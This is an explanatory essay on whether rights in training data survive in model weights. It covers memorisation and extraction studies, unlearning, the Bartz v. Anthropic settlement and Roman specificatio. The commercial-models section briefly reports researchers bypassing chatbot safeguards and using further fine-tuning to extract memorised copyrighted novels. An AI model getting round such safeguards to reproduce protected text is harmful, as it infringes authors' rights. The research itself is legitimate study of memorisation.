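# Whether rights in training data survive in trained model weights

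## How data become weights, and what it would mean for a right to survive

Generative AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude consist mostly of numbers. A short program sets the model's general structure, and a far larger file holds its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers obtain the weights by training, an automatic procedure run on enormous collections of text, images, sound and video. Other people hold rights in much of that material, including novelists, newspapers, photographers, record labels, hospitals and website operators. Training gives the developer a new and often very valuable set of weights, but anyone who opened the file would see only numbers. In the 2020s, judges, regulators and the drafters of contracts have had to consider whether rights in the training material extend to the weights. Lawyers faced a similar question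 long before, when someone made wine from another person's grapes or several farmers poured their grain into one heap.

### From a sentence to a file of numbers

Weights are the adjustable numbers in a model's formula. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of a company that wants to predict its sales from its advertising spending. The company might first guess that sales equal 2 times advertising spending, plus 5,000. That guess fits past records poorly, so a computer changes the two numbers, perhaps to 50 and 7,500, to bring the predictions closer to actual sales. A neural network, the type of formula behind generative AI, has billions of these numbers. They start out random, so the network produces gibberish at first.

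Suppose one page among the millions a developer collects contains the sentence "The lighthouse keeper painted the door green." The developer downloads and stores the page, then removes headers, page numbers and repetitions from the text. Next, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Each token has its own number in a fixed dictionary, and from this point the computer handles only numbers. The lighthouse sentence might become nine tokens: The, light, house, keeper, painted, the, door, green, and the full stop.

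Given the first token, the model computes a probability for each entry in the dictionary to come second. Given the first two, it does the same for the third, and so on, which makes eight predictions for nine tokens. Suppose that after "The lighthouse keeper painted the door" the model gives "red" a probability of 6 per cent and "green" 2 per cent. The right answer is "green", because that is the next word in the training sentence. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A perfect prediction scores zero, and this one scores −ln(0.02), or about 3.9.

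The software then works out, for every weight, how steeply the error would rise or fall if that weight moved a little, and shifts the weight in the direction that lowers the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

With an old weight of 0.5000, a slope of −0.2 and a step size of 0.001, the new weight is 0.5002. Once every weight has had its tiny shift, the probability of "green" might be 2.1 per cent instead of 2, which is roughly all the lighthouse sentence does on one pass. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) gives a version of the rule in which the software averages the slope over a batch of examples before changing any weight, so the sentence changes the weights together with, say, a recipe, a court judgment and a football report. The next batch starts from weights that all the earlier batches have changed.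 Nobody can therefore take the finished file and subtract one sentence's contribution by simple arithmetic.

After training, the developer can delete the page, the cleaned text and the tokens, and the model will work exactly as before. Many developers keep them anyway, and the Copyright Office cites public reporting that large developers often keep their datasets for later projects. Anyone who has the weights can copy and share them like any other file. When the Office wrote in 2025, users had downloaded the weights of one version of Meta's Llama 3 more than six million times within a month. Those users didn't need the training data, and most will never have seen any of it. Whether the people who held rights in that data could have a claim against them depends on what, if anything, survived in the weights.

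Scholars and companies describe that remainder in different ways. Franceschelli and colleagues treat the weights as a compressed version of the dataset, and conclude that they are either a reproduction of the works or, more likely, a derivative work (an adaptation, such as a translation or abridgement). Some commenters told the Copyright Office that a model holds no training examples and only learns from them by abstraction. File sizes limit how much text compression could preserve. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. At about 17 bits a token, that is some 255 trillion bits of text, against 1.1 trillion bits of weights, a ratio of around 230 to one. No lossless method comes near that ratio for ordinary prose, so most of the text cannot be in the weights word for word. Some of it can be, through memorisation, which is the encoding of a particular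 training item so that the model can produce it nearly word for word.

### What a "data owner" may hold

The law has no single right called ownership of data. A person who claims to be a "data owner" may hold one or more of the following rights.

| What the person holds | What it covers | What its holder can forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of a copy | One book, or the disk on which a file sits | Taking, using or damaging that object |
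| Copyright | The original expression in a text, image or recording | Copying the work, distributing it, performing or displaying it in public, and adapting it, unless an exception applies |
| EU database right | A collection in whose contents the maker has invested substantially | Extracting or re-using a substantial part of the contents |
| Trade secret | Information that has value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect | Acquiring, disclosing or using it by improper means, though not discovering it independently |
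| Rights over personal data | Information about an identifiable living person | Processing without a legal basis; in certain cases the person can also object or demand erasure |
| Contract right | Whatever the agreement names | Whatever the other party promised not to do; outsiders have promised nothing |

Most of these rights can apply to the same few words. If the lighthouse sentence comes from a novel, the author or publisher holds the copyright, while a reader owns the paper copy. If it comes from a care home's notes on a retired keeper, it is also personal data. If a hotel typed it into a chatbot under an agreement that the provider would not train on customers' inputs, the hotel has a contract right, whether or not the sentence is original enough for copyright.

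Owning a copy of a work is different from owning its copyright, as the case of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, clearly shows. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic owned every one of those copies and could destroy them as it liked. But the purchase did not affect the authors' copyright, and they could still sue over the scans. Ownership of a digital copy is less clear, because its possessor plainly owns the disk, but her rights to the file usually depend on a licence.

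Rights in data also depend on location. Lawyers at Sidley Austin, writing in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), note that the United States has no database right. A compiler of facts gets at most a thin copyright in an original selection or arrangement, which does not cover the facts themselves. The EU has a database right, but only makers based there can hold it, and it lasts fifteen years unless new investment renews it. Where no such right applies, contracts can provide some protection. A website's terms may bind a company that collects its pages automatically, though this may depend on whether the company clicked to accept the terms or they were only available through a link.

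### Three things that survival can mean

A rightsholder who says that a right survives in the weights may be making any of three claims. An ownership claim is a claim that the weights, or a share of them, belong to her. If it succeeded, she could sell her share or take her part of what the model earns, and if the developer went bankrupt, she could keep her property from its creditors. A control claim is a claim to stop others copying, selling or using the weights, or to have the weights destroyed, and it doesn't require ownership. A money claim is a claim to damages, profits or payment for the use of the data. It leaves the weights with the developer, and in a bankruptcy she would normally rank with the developer's other unsecured creditors.

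The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how much a money claim can achieve without the other two. Three authors sued in 2024 after Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and the case became a class action. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic pays $1.5 billion. In return, class members give up their claims over past downloading, scanning, keeping and use of the listed books, expressly including claims over the training of AI models and any claim for an injunction. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 a work before costs and fees. By April 2026, authors and publishers had filed claims for 440,490 of the 482,460 works. Several appeals followed, most from law firms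 over fees and one from a class member unhappy with the terms. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) warns that the appeals may delay payments.

The authors got no share in any model and no power to have one withdrawn. Anthropic must destroy the original files it downloaded and any copies that stem from them, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary from one of the firms that represented the class. A commentator in Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* concluded that authors and publishers "get money but no control over future AI training". Anthropic did not buy a licence, and claims over what its models produce remain open, as do claims over anything the company did after 25 August 2025. A novelist who could prove that a model's weights contain her book might therefore still argue that each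 later copying of those weights is a fresh infringement, but she would have to win that control claim separately.

Sources appear to disagree about which models Anthropic trained on the pirated books. The Associated Press report in Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) says the payment was for training Claude on pirated copies. According to the Authors Guild, Anthropic has represented that it did not train any commercially released model on any part of either dataset. William Alsup, the judge who heard the case in 2025, had written that the company trained various models on portions of both datasets. These accounts are consistent if those models stayed inside the company, but then the money paid for training settled a claim over models that no customer ever used. Much of the $1.5 billion is better understood as payment for downloading the books.

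### Accession, specificatio and commingling

Three old doctrines of property law deal with material that has gone into something new.

Accession is the rule that the owner of a principal thing acquires what is joined to it. For example, the owner of a coat acquires the thread a tailor sews into it. American courts also use the word for goods that someone's labour has transformed, such as logs a trespasser saws into boards.

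In legal systems descended from Roman law, the rule of specificatio determines who owns a new thing that one person makes from another person's material. Under the compromise that the emperor Justinian adopted in the sixth century, the owner of the material kept the new thing if it could be turned back into the material, as a bronze cup can be melted back into bronze. Wine can't be turned back into grapes, so it belonged to the maker.

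Commingling is the mixing of different owners' goods until nobody can tell them apart. Roman lawyers called it confusio for liquids and commixtio for solids. Modern law commonly gives each owner a share of the whole.

People turn to these rules because they are the oldest legal answers to the situation a rightsholder faces after training, and because each fits part of the process. The lighthouse sentence has become a tiny part of something very large. The developer has made a new kind of object, and no one can run the training backwards to recover the dataset. Averaging over batches resembles pouring many people's grain into one heap, except that developers have no agreed way to measure what each sentence added, as a merchant could by weighing each farmer's grain.

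Modern writers have already applied accession to AI, though mostly to claims by creators rather than data owners. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, calls it "ownership by connection" and argues that it is generally the most efficient way to decide who owns an autonomous AI system when people can trace the system to its creator. He traces ownership from the creator to the system and what it produces, while a data owner would have to trace it from the system back to the training material. The comparison with goods is obviously weak here, because a novelist still has her novel after a model is trained on it. Someone who presses another person's grapes leaves that person without grapes, and the Roman rules had to settle who got the one thing that remained. A separate difficulty is whether rules about tangible things can apply to information at all.

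### Lawful copying, and the developer's own title

One dispute often argued together with this one concerns the copying done before and during training. Developers copy works when they download them, when they move the dataset to faster storage, and perhaps again, briefly, each time the machine processes a batch. Each copy needs a licence or a legal justification, which in the United States is fair use, a defence that permits some copying without consent. According to the Copyright Office, discarding the data afterwards does not alter the analysis, because the copying has already happened. How a developer obtained its copies is a separate question. Judge Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not.

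Whether the data were obtained lawfully does not decide what happens to the weights. An unlawful download may end in a payment that leaves every model in place, as it did for Anthropic. Lawful access can still give rise to a claim, for instance when a supplier provides data under a contract that limits what the customer may do with any model trained on it.

The other dispute is over whether the developer owns the weights. Chambers considers weights unlikely to qualify for copyright because training, not a human author, generates them. Bare numbers are not patentable either, and as of mid-2026 no American court had squarely recognised copyright in weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) reaches much the same view, because people contribute only high-level choices to a process that involves much chance. In Europe, the database right might protect weights.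 *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, published by Wolters Kluwer, argues that it does but admits the main obstacle, which is that the EU's Court of Justice counts money spent on finding and collecting existing material but not on creating it. The article therefore has to treat training as an investment in structuring information that the dataset already contained. That argument is awkward for a developer who also needs to claim, in another case, that the weights retain nothing of the training data.

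A gap in the developer's title to the weights neither gives ownership of them to the people whose data went in nor defeats those people's claims. Somebody who photocopies a whole novel without permission gets no copyright in the photocopy, because an exact copy adds nothing original, but the photocopy can still infringe the author's copyright. In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe (2026) argues that weights fall outside copyright's rule on derivative works because they are functional and not expressive. That is a strong reason to refuse the developer a copyright in the weights, but a weaker one to reject the claim of a novelist whose chapter a user can get out of the model nearly word for word. McCabe mainly argues that developers hardly need the copyright, since they already decide by contract who may use and build on what their models have learned.

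## Books recovered from trained models

Researchers can test a novelist's claim that her chapter is still in a model's weights by giving the model some of her words and seeing whether it supplies the rest. Extraction means getting a memorised item out of a model by prompting it, that is, by giving it text to continue or answer. If a long passage comes out, it was almost certainly in the weights, because a model running on its own has nowhere else to get it. If nothing comes out, the passage may be absent, or it may need a different prompt. In 2025 and 2026, researchers recovered nearly complete novels from a few models, but little or nothing of most other books they tried.

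### The probability of a passage

A model gives every possible next token a probability, as it did with "red" and "green" in the lighthouse sentence. The chance that it will reproduce a passage word for word is the product of the probabilities it gives to the correct tokens, each one calculated with all the earlier tokens in view:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × p₅₀

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to passages of 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 0.99, it reproduces the whole passage about three times in five (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). At 0.9 per token, it does so about once in 190 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). A model can therefore assign a high probability to each correct token and still rarely reproduce the whole passage. In ordinary prose,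 many words have several plausible successors, and a few tokens at 2 per cent, like "green", bring the product close to zero.

To find these numbers, the researchers ran the real text through the model once and read off the probability of each correct token, so they did not have to send thousands of prompts. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average of about 0.87 per token. To check that a model could not reach this level by luck, they tested novels published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. In one of them, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no passage reached a trillionth of the threshold, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

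### Whole novels in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3. Meta trained its Llama models on this pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. The researchers picked half the books at random. The other half included popular titles, obscure ones, and works by authors who were suing Meta. For each book, they took a 50-token prompt and the 50 tokens after it, moved ten characters along, and repeated this to the end. They then calculated the share of the book covered by passages the model could reproduce.

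The table gives that share at three probability levels for two novels, J. K. Rowling's *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
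| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had both books in their training data. Results for most of the 200 books resemble those for *Sandman Slim*, and across Books3 Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages. The same model holds practically all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*, so averages of this kind, which defendants like to cite, are of little help in deciding any one author's claim. Popularity seems to matter, probably because popular books appear on the internet many times, in whole or in quotation. The developer's choices also seem to matter. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 49 per cent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, against 4 to 6 per cent for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

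These figures do not show whether someone without the book could extract it, because supplying a 50-token prompt for each 50-token piece requires half the text. Cooper and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output. It produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter*, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting or were American spellings for British ones. The only outside help was a chapter heading, which the software supplied whenever the model would otherwise have stopped at the end of a chapter. The method follows the most probable sequences without random sampling, so the same set-up produces the same text every time. Random sampling would almost certainly fail at this length, because even with a 0.99 probability of getting each token right, the odds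 against 100,000 correct tokens in a row are more than 10^400 to 1.

*Sandman Slim* failed the same test. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, print what Llama wrote from the novel's first few sentences: a fluent pastiche that names the hero, James Stark, although the prompt did not, and contains none of Kadrey's own continuation. The model had kept some facts about the book without keeping its text, and copyright protects only the text. (Lemley, a law professor, has represented Meta and Anthropic in copyright suits, though he had no clients as of July 2026.)

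Word-for-word matching misses a copied passage with one altered comma, even though such a passage would infringe copyright just as an exact copy would. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues allowed small differences, which raised the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract from the open model OLMo 2 32B from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent.

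The second change concerns text that is in the weights but that the model hardly ever outputs. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, paired each of four books in Llama's training data with a newer book by the same author, which the model could not have seen. They removed quotations of older works from the newer book and used the highest probability the model gave any remaining passage as a threshold. Passages in the older book that scored above it counted as memorised. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B has memorised 68.5 per cent of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 per cent of the novel would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7 per cent with small differences allowed. Passages near the bottom of the memorised range have a probability of about 10⁻²¹, so even at a thousand attempts a second, it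 would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a good chance of seeing one.

The gap matters to anyone with a control claim because Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find a copy in the weights only where extraction is straightforward. Most of what Llama has memorised of *The Da Vinci Code* might then not count as a copy.

### Commercial models

Companies such as OpenAI and Google do not release the weights of their main products, and they add safeguards meant to stop the models from reciting books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such products in August and September 2025 on thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright. They supplied only a short piece of each book's opening, so the model had to produce everything after it. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the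 right order. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok continued the book when asked. The researchers first had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, which may affect whom a court would blame for the copy. Settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. It also shows only the most successful results. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama was already known to have memorised, and most of their runs on copyrighted books still recovered 10 per cent or less. However, even a small percentage can be a lot of text. The 4 per cent recovered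 from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words. That model refused to continue after the first chapter, but the refusal is not evidence that the other chapters are missing from its weights. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the four models to have trained on it, and recovered nothing.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that leading models, after some further training, reproduced up to 85–90 per cent of certain books. Plaintiffs and prospective plaintiffs were asking about using the study in court, so Cooper (2026) wrote a reply, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, which argues that the measurement behind this figure is invalid. The study counts any run of five matching words, whereas researchers normally require 50 tokens. Its prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages, from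 which a capable model could rebuild short phrases. It also did not run the whole procedure on books the models had never seen.

Good evidence supports the objection to short matches. In the Wikipedia tests of Cooper and colleagues, OLMo 2 32B correctly completed 7.54 per cent of ten-token passages from its training data, but the false-positive rate, estimated from articles outside that data, was 1.84 per cent. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore predictable English. With 50-token passages, the false positives almost disappeared. Cooper accepts the study's long unbroken passages, of up to about 460 words, as real extraction, but the study does not prove that it recovered most of a book.

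### How much the weights can hold

A limit on storage explains why the results for most books resemble those for *Sandman Slim*. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences of tokens. Random data contain no grammar or other regularity to learn, so whatever a model retains must be memorisation. As the dataset grew, the amount retained rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or weight. Storing each weight at twice the precision raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83.

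If the figure held for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, that model could memorise about 252 billion bits, or about one-sixtieth of a bit for each of the 15 trillion tokens in its training set. Even on the generous assumption that good compression could reduce ordinary prose to 2 bits a token, the weights could hold at most 126 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the training set, with no room for anything else.

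But 126 billion tokens is more than a million novels of 100,000 tokens each. A single novel, even at an uncompressed 17 bits a token, would take up about seven millionths of the model's capacity. The arithmetic refutes the claim that a model contains everything it trained on, but it is no defence against an individual author, who has to show that the model contains her book.

The 3.6-bit figure is uncertain. Lemley and Cooper warn against applying it to commercial models because it comes from small models under special conditions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, which came from made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits from a similar test with random labels. Lower figures leave room for fewer books, so the conclusion about the training set as a whole still holds.

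Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text. The models memorised particular examples until they reached capacity. With still more data, they lost some of that detail as they learned patterns that many examples share. The researchers predict that, for the average item in a modern training set, nobody will be able to tell reliably from the model whether the item was included. The owner of such an item would have to prove its use from the developer's records.

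### Compressed copies or shared patterns

Franceschelli and colleagues call the weights a compressed version of the dataset, relying on a close link between prediction and compression. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, uses about −log₂(p) bits for a token to which the model gives probability p. Stored at 17 bits a token, a 50-token passage takes 850 bits. Someone who has a model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 needs to store only about 8 bits to recover the same passage, and less than one bit at 0.99, because the model supplies the rest of the information.

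Some of that saving comes from general knowledge of English, which would shorten the encoding of any English passage, including one the model never saw in training. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the model with a reference model that represents this general knowledge. If the reference model needs 150 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 8, the difference of 142 bits is information about that particular text.

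Franceschelli and colleagues give the example of "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a sentence the linguist Noam Chomsky made up to show that grammatical English can be nonsense. After "Colorless", Llama 3 70B gave "green" a probability of 0.2 and "red" or "blue" 0.003. It gave each of the next three words more than 0.9. General knowledge, including what the words mean, can hardly explain these predictions.

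AI companies usually argue that weights hold patterns, not files. Anthropic, defending a suit by music publishers, used the phrase "statistical correlations". Lemley and Cooper consider this description accurate but too general. Nobody can point to the numbers that make up *Harry Potter* the way one can point to a text file on a disk. Even developers generally do not know where a model stores a given item. The weights that help produce Rowling's sentences also help produce recipes and court judgments. They produce text only when combined with a prompt and a rule for choosing among the probable tokens.

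Trained models probably retain patterns from most of their training data rather than copies of it. In 2022 Emad Mostaque, who then ran the image-model company Stability AI, boasted of having "squished" two billion images into a file of two to four gigabytes, or one to two bytes per image. A file that small can store what many images have in common, but not a copy of each one.

The companies' answer works less well for a memorised novel. If "Mr. and Mrs. D" leads a model to produce 304 pages of Rowling, the pattern it has stored carries the same information as the text. The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT "a blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web", and Lemley and Cooper add that some parts of the picture are sharp. How much this should matter in law is disputed. In late 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contained copies of its training data.

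### Taking a book out again

If a court or a contract requires a developer to remove a work, deleting the training files does not remove it from the model, because the weights stay the same. An engineer cannot simply erase the weights that store the work, since no one knows which they are. Methods that try to solve this problem are called machine unlearning.

Exact unlearning means retraining the model from the start without the work. The deleted file then has no influence on the new weights, but the developer has to pay for the whole training run again. The new model may still memorise some of the work's words, because they also appear elsewhere in the training data. The seven largest models in the 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues had all memorised the same two stretches of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Both contain famous quotations that many websites repeat. If a developer removed only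 the file of the novel before retraining, the new model could probably still recite those quotations.

Approximate unlearning keeps the existing weights and adjusts them further. In the simplest version, the developer takes the training rule and changes a sign:

new weight = old weight + step size × slope of the error on the unwanted text

Each training step now makes the unwanted text less probable. The developer usually trains on other material at the same time so the model keeps its general abilities. This is far cheaper than retraining from scratch, but it is hard to know when the text is gone.

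Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of every token in a memorised passage from 0.99 to 0.7. The chance of getting all 50 tokens by random sampling falls from 60 per cent to about one in 56 million, so a tester who tried a few thousand prompts would report success. But each correct token is still the most probable one, so anyone who set the model to always choose the most probable token would recover the passage word for word. Random sampling can also understate memorisation in a model that has had no unlearning. Llama had memorised several times more of *The Da Vinci Code* than 100,000 attempts would be likely to reproduce.

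Experiments on chatbots show that a model can retain text it no longer produces. After the main training, companies train these models further to answer like assistants and decline certain requests, and the models then seldom recite their training data. Cooper recounts that researchers gave ChatGPT some further training and then obtained pieces of *New York Times* articles it had memorised earlier. The long passages in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* came from models that refuse direct requests for lengthy extracts. These results do not prove that every unlearning method fails, because the companies were trying to change how the models behave, not to remove the articles or books. However, a developer who claims to have removed a work needs better evidence than the fact that the model no longer recites it.

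Unlearning also affects only the copy of the weights that the developer adjusts. By a conservative estimate, Llama 3.1 70B had been downloaded a million times by mid-2025, and every copy downloaded before the unlearning would still contain *Harry Potter*.

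## Wine from another's grapes: the Roman dispute and the civil codes

An author whose novel cannot be cleanly removed from a model is like a grower who cannot recover her grapes after a neighbour has made them into wine. Roman jurists disagreed for generations about who owned the wine, and their answers still shape the civil codes of continental Europe.

### Two schools and a compromise

Around AD 160 the jurist Gaius described the dispute in a textbook, *The Four Commentaries of Gaius on the Institutes of the Civil Law*. If you make wine from my grapes, oil from my olives, a cup from my silver, a ship from my timber or an ointment from my drugs, is the product yours or mine? Medieval lawyers named the subject specificatio, from a Latin phrase for making a new kind of thing, according to *Nova Species* (van der Merwe, 2004).

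Rome then had two rival schools of jurists. The Sabinians, who followed Sabinus and Cassius, gave the wine to the owner of the grapes. The Proculians, who followed Nerva and Proculus, gave it to the maker. A longer passage by Gaius, translated in *The Digest or Pandects* (Scott, 1932), adds their reasons. The Sabinians argued that nobody can make an article without materials, so the owner of the materials should own the article. The Proculians replied that the article had belonged to nobody before the maker made it. Both statements are true, so neither refutes the other. Van der Merwe repeats the usual explanation that the Sabinians took from the Stoics the view that the essence of a thing is its matter, while the Proculians took from Aristotle the view that it is its form.

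Gaius also reported a middle opinion, the reducibility test. Under this test, a silver cup belongs to the owner of the silver because it can be melted down again, but wine or mead belongs to the maker because it can't be turned back into its ingredients. The emperor Justinian made the test law in 533 in his *Institutes*, a student textbook with the force of statute (available in English from Project Gutenberg).

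The test does not depend on value. A smith who makes a masterpiece out of another man's silver loses it to the silver's owner, while anyone who treads a basket of another man's grapes keeps the wine. Justinian lists ships and chairs among the disputed products but does not say how the test applies to them. A shipwright can turn a ship back into planks but not into a tree, so the result depends on which of the two is taken to be the material.

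The Roman texts disagree about who owns threshed grain. In the *Institutes*, grain is among the products that cannot be returned to their original form, so the thresher should own it. But in the *Digest*, a collection of jurists' writings that Justinian issued in the same year, Gaius approves of the jurists who gave the grain to the owner of the ears, because each grain was already complete inside the ear and the thresher only uncovers it. Most of the Dutch jurists who later built on Roman law agreed with Gaius, but Johannes Voet objected that one could equally call wine complete inside the grape.

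Justinian added a rule for a maker who supplies part of the material. If he makes mead from his own wine and another person's honey, he owns the mead because he has contributed material as well as labour. The *Institutes* set no minimum share. Murillo Villar (2025), in *El delito de furtum en la specificatio y en otras figuras afines*, a study of theft and specificatio, takes the rule to displace the reducibility test altogether, with the maker compensating the owner of the honey. That reading may go too far. Justinian's examples are mead, ointment and woollen cloth, none of which is easy to turn back into its materials, and it seems unlikely that a smith could keep a cup made from another person's silver by adding a little of his own.

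Jurists gave different reasons why the maker might own the wine. Some reasoned that the grapes had perished, so the wine had no owner and the maker was the first to take it. Others saw ownership as his reward for skill and labour, but Roman law gave no such reward to someone who dyed another person's wool or repaired her property. Van der Merwe is more convinced by the German scholar Franz Wieacker, who argued that an owner suing for her property had to identify it in court and could no longer do so once it had changed enough. On this view, the rule deals with a problem of proof, not with who deserves the wine.

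### What the loser kept

The owner of the grapes might lose the wine but still have a claim. If the maker had stolen the grapes, Gaius allowed her a theft action, which brought a penalty of twice the value, or four times if someone caught the thief in the act. He also allowed her the condictio, a personal claim for the loss itself. (She has the condictio in the Latin text that Murillo Villar prints, though Scott's English translation appears to deny it.) She could bring both claims, but only for money.

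According to Murillo Villar, a person who innocently made wine from another's grapes owed nothing in Gaius's day, and a general rule against unjust enrichment first required him to pay for the grapes under Justinian.

Scholars dispute whether a thief who made wine from stolen grapes could become its owner. Murillo Villar concedes that no surviving text requires good faith, but infers the requirement because otherwise the law would have legitimised theft. This argument relies partly on the jurist Ulpian. When a thief makes cups from stolen silver or juice from stolen grapes, Ulpian gives the victim the condictio for the product as well as for the raw material. Elsewhere he allows only the owner of stolen goods to bring the condictio, which suggests that the victim still owned the product. Gaius, however, explains that the victim may bring the condictio because nobody can sue for the return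 of a thing that no longer exists. He would hardly have needed that explanation if the victim owned the wine. Gaius's text is probably the better evidence, because at least one scholar believes that Justinian's compilers rewrote the part of Ulpian's passage about grapes.

Some later authorities were stricter. The *Siete Partidas*, the law code of the thirteenth-century Castilian king Alfonso X, let a good-faith maker keep wine or oil if he paid for the material. A maker who knew the material belonged to someone else lost both the product and his expenses. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius also required good faith. Voet did not, reasoning that a maker's honesty cannot affect whether the grapes still exist.

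Scots law takes the same position as Grotius. George Joseph Bell, whom Scottish courts treat as an authority, gave the product to the workman only if he had destroyed the materials in good faith. In *McDonald v Provan* (1960), someone had welded the front half of a stolen vehicle to the back half of another. The court was willing to assume that the result was a new thing, but it refused to apply specificatio because a mechanic could separate the two halves and because good faith was missing. Since either ground would have been enough, the case is only moderate authority on what happens when a thief makes something that nobody can undo.

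In Scotland, even an honest maker may have to pay the full value of the materials he used. The Scottish Law Commission's *Corporeal Moveables*, a consultation paper of 1976, discusses *International Banking Corporation v Ferguson, Shaw & Sons* (1910). The defendants had bought oil at a fair price from a seller who had no authority to sell it, and turned it into lard with materials of their own. They made a profit of £6 4s, but the court ordered them to pay the oil's owners its full value. If they had resold the oil at a profit instead, they would have owed only that profit. The Commission proposed that an honest maker should owe no more than his gain at the time of manufacture, while a dishonest one should be liable as if he still had the material.

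English law is less settled here than textbooks suggest. They usually state that the maker gets the best title to a new thing and the former owner of the materials gets at most a claim for damages, but Waghorn, in *Specificatio's Raw Materials*, questions whether English law contains any such rule.

### The German and French codes

Under section 950 of the German Civil Code, in force since 1900, a person who makes a new movable thing by processing or transforming material owns it, unless the processing is worth substantially less than the material. This applies even if the thing can be turned back into its material. The maker need not act in good faith, so even a thief can own what he makes. German courts usually calculate the value of the processing by subtracting the value of the materials from the value of the new thing. Once the maker becomes owner, all earlier rights in the material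 end. Under section 951, a person who loses rights this way can claim compensation in money under the rules on unjust enrichment, but she cannot demand that the maker restore the material to its earlier state. She can still sue for damages if the maker committed a wrong.

The French Civil Code of 1804 starts from the opposite position. Under article 565, judges decide disputes over movables with different owners by natural equity, using the articles that follow as examples. Article 570 lets the owner of the material claim the new thing if she pays for the labour, whether or not the material can return to its first form. But if the labour is worth far more than the material, article 571 lets the worker keep the thing and pay for the material.

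Two further French rules have no counterpart in section 950. If a maker combines his own material with another person's and the materials cannot be conveniently separated, article 572 makes the two people co-owners and counts the maker's labour towards his share. Article 575 then requires an auction for their common benefit. Under article 576, an owner whose material was used without her knowledge, and who could claim the new thing, may instead ask for the same quantity and quality of material, or for its value. Article 577 adds damages where they are due.

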